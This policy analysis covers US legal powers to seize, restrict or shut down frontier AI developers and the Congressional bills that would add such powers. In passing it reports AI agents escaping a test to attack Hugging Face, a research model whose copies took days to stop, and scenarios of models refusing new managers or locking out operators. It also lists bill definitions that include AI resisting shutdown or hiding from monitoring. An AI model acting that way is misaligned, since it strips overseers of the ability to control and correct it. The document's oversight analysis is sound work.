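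The purpose of these laws is to get production out of a plant, so a president who seized a data center just to switch off a dangerous model would have little support in any of them.

### Taking property outright

Eminent domain is the government's power to take private property for public use, for which the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation." Officials need a statute that authorizes the taking, and most of these statutes concern land. For example, 40 U.S.C. 3113 lets an agency condemn real estate it already has authority to acquire. Under a companion law, the government can get title as soon as it files a declaration and deposits its own estimate of the price with the court.

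The Defense Department could use these laws to acquire a data center's land and building if Congress had approved and funded the project. No general statute lets the government acquire the developer's weights or shares, but Congress could pass one. In the 1970s, Congress had the main lines of several bankrupt railroads transferred to a new company, Conrail, and the former owners spent years in court over the price.

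### Using inventions and copying weights

Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, a patent owner cannot stop the federal government from using an invention and can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims. The same rule protects a contractor that uses the invention for the government and with the government's consent, and a similar rule applies to copyrighted work. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary threatened to buy generic versions of a patented antibiotic, and its maker, Bayer, cut the price.

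The Defense Department could therefore hire one developer to build a military model with a training method that another developer had patented. Patents are public, though, and developers keep their most valuable methods secret. Section 1498 lets the government use what it already has or can work out for itself, but it does not require a company to hand over any files.

Copyright law might matter if the government already holds a copy of a model. Suppose a federal department kept running Claude on its own classified network after its contract with Anthropic ended. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it does, Anthropic could claim money for the infringement but could not get a court order to stop it. Anthropic could also sue for breach of contract.

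The Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so a law that made developers surrender their weights would probably require the government to pay them. xAI has tried a version of this argument against a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. Lawfare reports that in March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law, because xAI had not shown that the high-level disclosures threatened any trade secret. xAI has appealed. Because model weights are themselves trade secrets, a developer ordered to hand them over would have a much stronger case.

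### What a takeover would cost

Courts usually measure just compensation by market value at the time of the taking. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, the Associated Press reported in November 2026. That is close to the federal government's discretionary spending in fiscal year 2024, which the Congressional Budget Office put at about $1.8 trillion and which covers the armed forces and most other programs Congress funds year by year.

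$1.75 trillion ÷ $1.8 trillion = 97%

Shareholders might also demand the kind of premium that buyers pay in ordinary takeovers. At 20%, the price would rise to $2.1 trillion.

*Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) suggests that the government could take control of Anthropic more cheaply by taking just two special shares, which outweigh all the others. Taking 51% of the stock would give it control of a company with one vote per share, but not of Anthropic, where that much stock would cost about $890 billion. A trust holds one of the special shares, which lets it appoint a majority of the board. A company set up for the founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the votes. Neither share has any claim on Anthropic's economic value, so the government could argue that they are worth little.

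Porcaro accepts that a court might be skeptical and that control of Anthropic must be worth something. If a court valued that control at even 1% of the company, the two shares would cost $17.5 billion. The other shareholders would also sue if the seizure drove down the stock, and a 20% fall would cost them $350 billion. Porcaro thinks their case could be surprisingly weak, partly because Anthropic warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests. But investors who accepted that risk did not necessarily accept the risk of a government takeover. The president would still need a statute to take either share.

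The government would pay rent for a temporary seizure, but even that could be expensive. After the Army took over an Omaha laundry during World War II, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim for the lost value of its customer routes as well as for the use of the plant. An AI company's customers could switch to a competitor in a day, so it might have a similar claim. Under the 1917 law, an owner who rejects the president's figure gets half of it and has to sue for the rest, so someone who turned down $20 billion for a data center would receive $10 billion at first.

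Weights alone would be harder to price, because developers rarely sell their best ones. Courts generally ask what the owner has lost, not what the government has gained. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion a month for a year, including $100 million over the year from federal agencies:

- If the government copied the weights and ran them only for its own agencies, the developer would lose about $100 million in sales.
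- If the government took the model and barred the developer from using it, the loss could be the full $12 billion.
- If the developer could train a replacement in four months for $2 billion, the loss would be closer to $6 billion, made up of the training cost and four months' earnings.

If the government let the weights leak, the developer could also claim for whatever its competitors learned from them.

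### Buying shares

The government can avoid most of these problems if a company agrees to give it a stake. In August 2025 it acquired 433 million shares of the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9% of the company, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen 2026). The government now holds stakes in 40 companies.

Intel received $8.9 billion in grants it had already won, mostly under the CHIPS Act. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents showing how officials got the deal. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation." The lawyer accepted that the board could say no, but said a refusal would have consequences he could not predict. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and got better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

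The government's stake in Intel does not give it control of the company. The government has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*.

Its legal basis is also disputed. The administration relies on the CHIPS Act, the DPA and other supply-chain laws, which earlier administrations used for grants, loans and subsidies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, by a former Pentagon official, points out that Congress has expressly allowed only a few agencies, such as the International Development Finance Corporation, to take equity. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning when it rejected the emergency tariffs.

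Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, finds the Pentagon's likely justifications for its own stakes legally inadequate. But LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* quotes Peter Harrell's view that the government has "colorable legal authority" to take stakes on a far greater scale than in the past. An Intel shareholder has brought the question to a federal court in Delaware, which has set a hearing for December 10, 2026.

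President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's Altman then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% to a public fund, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

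The government mostly can't acquire shares in these companies the way it did with Intel, because they have no large unpaid grants to convert. At Anthropic's first-day value, a 5% stake would cost $87.5 billion, and the $8.9 billion that went to Intel would buy about 0.5%. A donation is more realistic. The Commerce Department may accept gifts of property that help its work (15 U.S.C. 1522), so it could plausibly take donated shares. But ordinary shares in Anthropic would give the government very little say in how the company trains or releases its models.

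### Why banks are different

When a bank fails, its regulator can close it and appoint the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC immediately takes over the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers, and can run the bank, sell it or wind it up. Courts generally cannot stop the FDIC from using these powers. In March 2023, regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday, and insured customers had access to their money by Monday.

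Banks accept the possibility of receivership when they take a government charter and deposit insurance. A frontier developer needs neither, and no agency can put one into receivership for having a dangerous model. A bankruptcy court can appoint a trustee to run an insolvent company, and the Federal Trade Commission sometimes persuades a court to appoint a receiver for a fraudulent business. Neither power would apply to a solvent, honest developer that had trained a dangerous model.

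### Staff who can resign

Even a lawful takeover might not get the government what it wanted. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by a former frontier laboratory engineer who writes as jhallard, argues that there is no fixed recipe for building the best models and that much of the necessary knowledge is held by a few researchers, many of them rich enough to quit. In jhallard's scenario, the government forces a laboratory to retrain its model. Work slows, a few senior people leave, and investors and customers follow. The government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

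If the government took control of an AI company, it would have no way to make the employees stay. The 1948 seizure law leaves workers' ordinary employment protections in place, and the priorities power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) does not cover employment contracts. OpenAI's staff showed how much power they have in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman as CEO, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

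The objection matters less if the government only wants to use or switch off an existing model. A small team with the weights and enough chips could run it for years, although newer models might overtake it within months.

jhallard also offers a reply to the main argument. Laboratories are trying to automate their own research, and a company that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated research operation would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers. The government could replace the executives. On this view, a patient government might eventually get control without driving away the people it needed, though jhallard considers it an open question whether AI can replace the core researchers. The new managers might also find that the models refused some of their instructions, as Claude does in jhallard's invented scenario.

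## How could a developer challenge these orders in court, and how fast?

A developer can usually get a first ruling on a government order within a few weeks, and a trial court's final judgment may take about six months. Export orders can take effect the day they are issued and are among the hardest to challenge, because Congress exempted them from most of the law that lets courts review agencies. Developers can still bring free-speech claims against export orders, but the strength of those claims depends on what the government has ordered.

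### From the order to a ruling

A developer that thinks an order is unlawful can refuse it and raise its objections if the government takes it to court. But if the judge disagrees, its managers could go to prison. In discussing the threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic, Rozenshtein cites Charlie Bullock's view that the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Judges can sometimes grant one within days.

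A restraining order normally lasts up to two weeks, while the judge considers a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends. To get either, the developer has to show that it will probably win, that without it the developer will suffer harm that a later victory cannot repair, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor the developer.

Anthropic's California lawsuit over its supply-chain designation shows how long these steps can take. Most of the dates come from Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*:

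| Step | Date in 2026 | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic sues and asks for emergency relief | March 9 | 0 |
| Judge Lin holds a scheduling conference | March 10 | 1 |
| Hearing on the injunction | March 24 | 15 |
| Lin grants a preliminary injunction | March 26 | 17 |
| The injunction takes effect | April 2 | 24 |
| Final judgment | August 27 | 171 |

Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction without first issuing a temporary restraining order, then delayed it for a week so that the government could ask an appeals court to block it. The government appealed but did not seek an emergency stay. In Anthropic's parallel case, the D.C. Circuit refused emergency relief after four weeks and ruled 200 days after filing.

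Courts can move faster when they face a deadline. In September 2020 a judge blocked the ban on new TikTok downloads nine days after the company sued, a few hours before the ban was due to start. But an "is informed" letter takes effect on receipt, so it gives the court no such deadline. If Anthropic had sued on June 12, the day it received one, and the case had moved at the pace of its March lawsuit, the injunction would have come on June 29 and taken effect on July 6, six days after the government withdrew the controls on June 30.

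### What a judge can review

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which lets a court set aside an action that exceeds the agency's authority, skips a required procedure or is "arbitrary and capricious," for example because the agency's explanation contradicts its own evidence. The laws that matter most for frontier AI differ in how much of this review they allow and in whether the developer or the government must go to court first.

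| Law | Who usually has to sue | What the court can review |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) | Developer | Constitutional claims and clear violations of the statute |
| Foreign investment review (CFIUS) | Investor or developer, in the D.C. Circuit for claims against the committee | The committee's actions and the fairness of the process, but not the president's decision to block a deal |
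| DPA | Developer, for an order to supply something | The agency's authority, reasons and compliance with required procedures |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | FTC, to enforce a demand for information or get an injunction | Whether the demand is lawful and relevant, or whether the company probably broke the law |

Section 4821 of title 50 exempts ECRA from the APA's provisions on judicial review and from most of its procedural rules. A developer therefore cannot win merely by showing that an export order was unreasonable. It can still argue that the department acted wholly outside its authority, but courts set a high bar for this kind of claim, which the Supreme Court compared to a Hail Mary pass in 2025. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company made such a claim after the department put it on a list of restricted foreign companies. The D.C. Circuit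 found that the company was unlikely to prove that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

The exemption also complicates the argument that remote access to a model is not an export. *Loper Bright*, the 2024 case that ended judges' deference to agencies, rested on the APA's section on judicial review. Government lawyers could argue that the ruling does not apply to ECRA because that section does not. A developer would reply that interpreting statutes is a judge's job with or without the APA. The developer would have a better chance with a claim that requires less interpretation, such as that the department skipped the interagency process section 4817 requires before the department controls an emerging technology.

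The main precedent for foreign investment orders is *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit could not review his judgment about the threat, but it held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The ruling came almost two years after the order.

The DPA exempts its regulations from the APA's rulemaking procedures, but not from judicial review. Courts would therefore review a Commerce Department order under the APA's usual standards. If the president signed the order, the developer could not challenge the president's action under the APA, but could still sue the officials who carried it out, as the steel companies did in 1952.

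A developer has the most time under the FTC Act. It can ask the commission to withdraw a civil investigative demand, and if the commission refuses, the developer generally faces no penalty until a judge orders it to comply.

### Constitutional claims

Courts assume that Congress did not mean to block constitutional claims unless it clearly said so. A developer can therefore argue, even against an export order, that the government denied it due process or violated its freedom of speech. (A claim for compensation is separate, and would not normally stop the order.)

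The free-speech claim that succeeded in Anthropic's California case did not depend on whether an AI model's output is speech. The company argued that officials had punished it for what its executives said in public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a company making this claim has to show that:

- it engaged in protected speech;
- the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking;
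- the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

The government then has to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway. Its lawyers argued that Anthropic's statements were just part of a contract negotiation, but Lin replied that arguments over a contract can involve matters of great public importance. She cited a brief from 38 people who work at major AI companies to show that the measures would discourage others. Even this argument might fail, since the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims in the parallel case.

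A retaliation claim needs evidence that officials meant to retaliate. If officials quietly ordered a developer to withdraw a model because it could attack power grids, the developer would instead have to argue that the First Amendment protects the model itself or its answers.

### Is a model speech?

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program and sued in 1995. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed that source code could be protected expression because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint (a restriction on speech before it happens). But the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules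 before the court ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

The government can regulate code even when the First Amendment protects it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program online because the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it conveyed. Such a restriction must serve a substantial government interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

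These cases apply less clearly to model weights than to source code, because people don't read weights. Developers have a stronger argument that the choices behind the weights are expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority explained that a company engages in expression when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to show. A developer that trains a model to discuss abortion in a balanced way, or to refuse to write racist jokes, can claim to be doing something similar.

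However, the majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior. Justice Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners let an AI tool decide what is hateful.

Legal scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued that it generally should, partly because users have a right to receive information and to use a model to create their own speech. Peter Salib argued in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that an answer is nobody's speech, because the developer does not know what the model will write and does not intend to convey that particular message. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at an early stage of the case, that a chatbot's answers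 were speech.

Salib's argument is strong against a developer that claims each answer as its own speech, but weaker against users who claim a right to receive those answers. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, even though the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. A person who asks a model about tax policy has a similar interest in the answer. The users' claim is much weaker when the model is breaking into a server, because no one is reading its output.

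### Reporting, release and retraining

**A reporting duty** is the easiest of these orders to defend. Governments routinely require companies to file confidential reports, and answers about computing power and test results would be mostly factual. Public disclosure is harder to defend. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require companies to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising if the rule is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts disagree about how far this extends beyond advertising. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and misinformation, because it forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. The government could therefore probably require a developer to report how often its model helped testers write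 malicious code, but perhaps not to explain which political views the developer considers extreme.

**Challenges to a release ban** are harder to predict. An order that stopped a developer from publishing open weights would resemble the encryption cases, and courts are very suspicious of prior restraints. If the model could take down a power grid, the government could argue that it was restricting a tool rather than speech. The government would have a somewhat better case with a closed model because the developer is selling a service rather than publishing the model, but the order would still need to be reasonably narrow. The June export order cut off access to recipes and history lessons as well as help with hacking, so a court that treated the model's answers as speech would ask why better filters were not enough. A ban based on a model's political opinions would almost certainly fail.

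**Forced retraining** gives the developer its best free-speech argument when the order concerns the model's values. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites with a message the designer rejected. Rozenshtein points out that if training choices are editorial, making Anthropic remove Claude's objections to mass surveillance would force it to express values it rejects. The government would probably cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court allowed Congress to withhold funds from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters equal access. That condition regulated the schools' conduct and did not require them to endorse the military. The case is a good comparison for an order to drop contractual limits on Claude, which would leave the model unchanged, but a weaker one for an order to rewrite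 how Claude answers moral questions. An order to fix a flaw that lets hackers take over the model would raise little free-speech concern.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic did not challenge the June export order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose drafting and case-management software for lawyers depended on Anthropic's models, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Legion is American, but some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

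Legion told the court that it was falling behind competitors and could not catch up later, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime.

Legion's complaint alleged that the order violated ECRA, the emergency economic powers law and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The APA claim had to overcome the exemption in section 4821. Harvard Law Review notes that Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials," which the emergency law protects. The government could have replied that it had issued the order under ECRA, which has no identical protection for such materials. Legion's best argument was probably that the department had exceeded its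 authority under ECRA.

No judge ruled on Legion's claims. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once it regained access. Diana Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that any company building on American AI still faced the same threat. Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and to end again before a court can rule, but Legion would have had to show that the government was reasonably likely to cut off its access again.

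### Why developers comply with doubtful orders

Anthropic refused the Defense Department's contract terms in February, at the risk of losing a customer and being blacklisted, but obeyed the export order in June. Its managers could have gone to prison if they had kept the models running and a court had later upheld the order. Obeying also let the company negotiate, and it got its models back before a lawsuit would probably have helped. Asked about Legion's case, Anthropic pointed to a statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working with it to resolve the matter.

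A developer also has to consider that the same officials may test its next model, decide on an export license for it or buy it for their agencies. Even a company with a strong case may prefer two weeks offline to years of bad relations with them.

This gives the government a reason to leave its powers untested. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that having a potential power can be enough to get results through consultation, without using it. If disobeying an order could mean prison, a company may comply even if it thinks there is only a 30% chance that a court will uphold the order. The government loses little by making the threat, and if it withdraws the order quickly, it can make the same threat to another company.

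If someone sues over a weakly justified order and wins, the government could lose a power it might need in a real emergency. Presidents could threaten other countries with emergency tariffs until the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources* that the emergency law did not authorize tariffs. Similarly, a ruling that remote access to a model is never an export would prevent a later administration from using export controls to block access by a foreign laboratory that was copying an American model, even if the danger was much clearer than it was in June.

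Developers can also use the threats as evidence. When Lin ruled against the Defense Department, she cited Hegseth's earlier threat to use the DPA as one sign that officials did not really fear sabotage. But suing is also risky for developers. When Anthropic challenged its exclusion under section 4713, the government's theory was untested, and an appeals court ruling now supports it.

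## Which missing powers would the bills before Congress supply?

Five bills before Congress would give the government firmer powers to learn about AI incidents, have outsiders assess the largest developers, block foreigners from using American chips and models remotely, and stop a dangerous model. None had become law by early December 2026. Even if all five passed, officials would have no general power to approve models before release or to take over a developer, and they could stop a training run only by showing that a catastrophe was close.

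### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the broadest of the five bills. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in the House in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four others. Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk," meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

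In an emergency the secretary could act on a preliminary determination and without warning. Suppose a developer receives such a provisional order on March 1:

- It has until March 11 to ask for a hearing.
- If it asks on the last day, the secretary has until April 10 to decide.
- The provisional order lapses on April 15 at the latest.
- A final order issued on April 10 would last until July 9, and the secretary could renew it for 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

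The developer could not ask a court to review the secretary's reasons until the final order, which in this example would come 40 days after the developer had to stop. The only exception is for claims that section 8 or the secretary's authority is itself unconstitutional, and a claim that officials were punishing the company for its speech might not qualify. If the secretary withdrew the order after 18 days, as happened with the June export order against Anthropic, a judge might never decide whether it was justified.

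A final order could be challenged in the federal district court in Washington, which could overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful, and then in the D.C. Circuit. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring 10 years in prison.

Section 8 would also become the only way for any official, "including the President," to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out improvised orders under the Defense Production Act (DPA). It might also rule out a grid security order, one of the government's better options today if a model attacks the power system. But this limit would apply only when officials give imminent catastrophic risk as their reason. The June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would get Anthropic's models, and a future secretary could give the same reason.

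### Would it stop a training run?

The word "development" in section 8 covers training, which no current law clearly lets officials stop, but the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. The 100,000-chip data center described earlier would need 29 days to reach that threshold, and until then a developer could argue that no frontier model existed. The government could reply that the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "initiated the training" of such a model. The government's reading is probably the better one, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or is being trained" to the definition.

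The required finding is a bigger obstacle. Partway through a run, tests on a saved copy of the model might show that it can already break into power grids. Before a run starts, officials would have only the behavior of earlier models as evidence, and it would be hard to call the risk "present or impending." The FRONTIER Act would therefore give the government a good legal basis for stopping some runs in progress, but only a strained one for forbidding a run before it starts.

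### Weight security and outside assessors

The bill would require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework would have to explain how the developer protects its model weights, and the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements. An outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report a theft of weights within 72 hours. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

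This comes close to making weight security compulsory, which current law does not do. But the text is unclear on whether the department could demand particular protections, such as a cap on outgoing traffic, or only a framework that covers weight security. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would decide this without deferring to the department.

The bill would also leave out some developers with dangerous models. A company counts as large only if, over three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million in revenue. A startup that had spent $5 billion on training but sold nothing would not need a framework, though it would still have to report a theft and obey an emergency order.

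The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would have access to the developer's systems, records and staff, and would report at least every six months on whether its safeguards were adequate. The department could demand extra assessments at any time. But the bill would not give government staff the right to test models themselves, and developers could release new models between assessments. Developers would have to respond to the assessor's recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require them to follow those recommendations.

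In return, section 9 would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, which could override much of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, prefers uniform standards to fifty different state rules.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that another cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted the committee to take up the bill that month and add language on containing AI systems in response to the Hugging Face break-in.

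### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* would give a shutdown power to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House on July 23, 2026. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to cut off users and shut a system down.

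The department could order a company to use that ability once a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

- unintended behavior that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- loss of control, which includes a system pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

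The last item is very broad, since it might cover an office assistant that misunderstands its instructions. In another respect the definition is too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested. The department could argue that the test ended when they escaped, but Congress should not leave that question to a judge. The bill's list of possible orders also omits stopping a training run.

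A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and the D.C. Circuit to review the order within 60 days. Neither request would automatically suspend the order. Companies would get to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but a shutdown order would have no expiry date.

A developer that disobeyed an order could be fined $20 million a day, but the bill has no criminal penalty. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day, so it could pay the fine and keep running. To make it comply, the department would need the attorney general to ask a court for an injunction.

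The AI Kill Switch Act also conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would override any other law that authorizes such restrictions without expressly referring to section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to that section. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, a developer could argue that the Department of Homeland Security had no power to order a shutdown to prevent an imminent catastrophe. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill, H.R. 9917, as in committee in August.

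### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Moran's other bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would create a standing federal duty to report incidents. Section 705 of the DPA supports such a duty only weakly. The Commerce Department would decide which models are dangerous enough to cover. Their developers would have seven days to report an incident, or less if serious harm was imminent or under way.

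They would have to report accidents, as well as near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. They would also have to report some discoveries, including that a model could speed up attacks on critical infrastructure or automate AI research.

To encourage honesty, the bill would keep these reports out of court cases against the developer and stop agencies from using them to regulate the developer. The department could still use a report to prevent a danger to the public, and prosecutors could still rely on evidence they found independently. A developer that failed to report could face a fine of $2 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The bill creates no special appeal process, so a developer would challenge a fine under the ordinary law on agency decisions.

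The House referred H.R. 9477 to its Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25 (LegiScan, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, 2026). If Congress passed all three bills as written, a developer that lost control of a model could have to report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours and again within seven days, and to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

### Remote access

The Remote Access Security Act would fill the gap in export law that made the June order against Anthropic doubtful. The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreign persons' network access to any item covered by export law, if the secretary determines that its use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

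Supporters in the House talked mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers. The bill would also cover chips that stay in the United States. Because software counts as an item, the bill would probably cover a foreigner's use of an American chatbot too.

The bill applies to any "foreign person," so a secretary could use it against customers in Canada or France. One cosponsor, Michael Baumgartner, told the House that the definition covers people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text contains no such list.

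Violations would carry the existing export penalties, including up to 20 years in prison. The bill would keep the exemption that prevents courts from reviewing most export decisions for reasonableness. It would also create a lot of work for cloud companies, which have assumed for nearly twenty years that providing computing power is not an export, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

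The House passed the bill, H.R. 2683, in January after a 51–0 committee vote. Its companion, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), came from two Republicans and two Democrats and went to the Banking Committee in December 2025.

### The DPA Modernization Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* would extend the DPA to September 2031 but narrow some of its powers. It would require a declared emergency or disaster to use the Title I clause on general control of the civilian market, so the requirement would probably apply to rationing AI chips across the industry but not to a single defense order. Such rationing could last a year, plus one 180-day extension. The Congressional Research Service reads the requirement more broadly, as limiting all use of Title I.

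The bill would also let the president use Title I only when "necessary" to promote the national defense, rather than "necessary or appropriate." This smaller edit could matter more in a dispute like the one over Claude. Under the new wording, Anthropic could have argued that an order was unnecessary because the military could buy from its competitors. The bill would also raise the maximum fine for disobeying an order from $10,000 to $100,000.

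The bill would also limit share purchases under the Act. The government's stake would have to stay below 15%. Before buying, officials would have to report that the company could not raise the money privately on reasonable terms, so a developer that can raise tens of billions of dollars would not qualify.

A House committee approved the bill, H.R. 7688, by 41 votes to none in April, and it had no Senate companion as of August.

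### The annual defense bill

Congress often passes smaller measures by adding them to the annual defense authorization bill. In June Warren Davidson, the DPA bill's main sponsor, tried this with his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). By mid-October the House had passed its defense bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In early December it was still unclear whether the final version would include Davidson's amendment or any of the other four bills.

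### What would still be missing

| Function | What the five bills would add | What would still have no firm authority |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Deadlines for incident reports | Little of importance |
| Compelled testing | Licensed assessors for the largest developers | Tests by government staff; approval before release |
| Directing compute | Nothing new, and limits on rationing | Long-term rationing of chips |
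| Restricting exports | Control of foreigners' remote access | Limits on Americans' use at home |
| Securing weights | Minimum rules for frameworks; private audits | Government inspections; rules for developers with little revenue |
| Halting training or deployment | Emergency orders | A ban on starting a run; a halt when harm is likely but not imminent |
| Seizing control | Nothing, and limits on buying shares | A peacetime takeover of a company or its models |

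### Should Congress create these powers?

*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group ARI, argues for binding government standards. ARI says each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It wants models to pass an evaluation before public release, and it wants a "fair and clearly defined procedure" for restricting the most dangerous ones. It also thinks the government should do the assessments at first, because a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist.

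The FRONTIER Act would provide the procedure but not the compulsory evaluation, and it would rely on private assessors from the start. The case for this approach is that a fixed test could soon be out of date, and waiting for government testers could keep useful models from hospitals and network defenders. But the developer would choose and pay its assessor, so a government power to repeat the tests is worth adding.

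Other critics think a shutdown power is dangerous or would not work. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* describes an AI that has locked out its operators, and dismisses such scenarios as good science fiction but bad policy. A shutdown could do harm if hospitals or utilities depended on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses this by telling the department to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its users to an earlier version.

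In July, OpenAI needed several days to find and stop every copy of its research model, even though it was trying to. That is a good reason to make developers build and maintain the ability to shut models down before they need it. The objection that a shutdown might not work is much stronger for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect them, according to a news story his office reposted.

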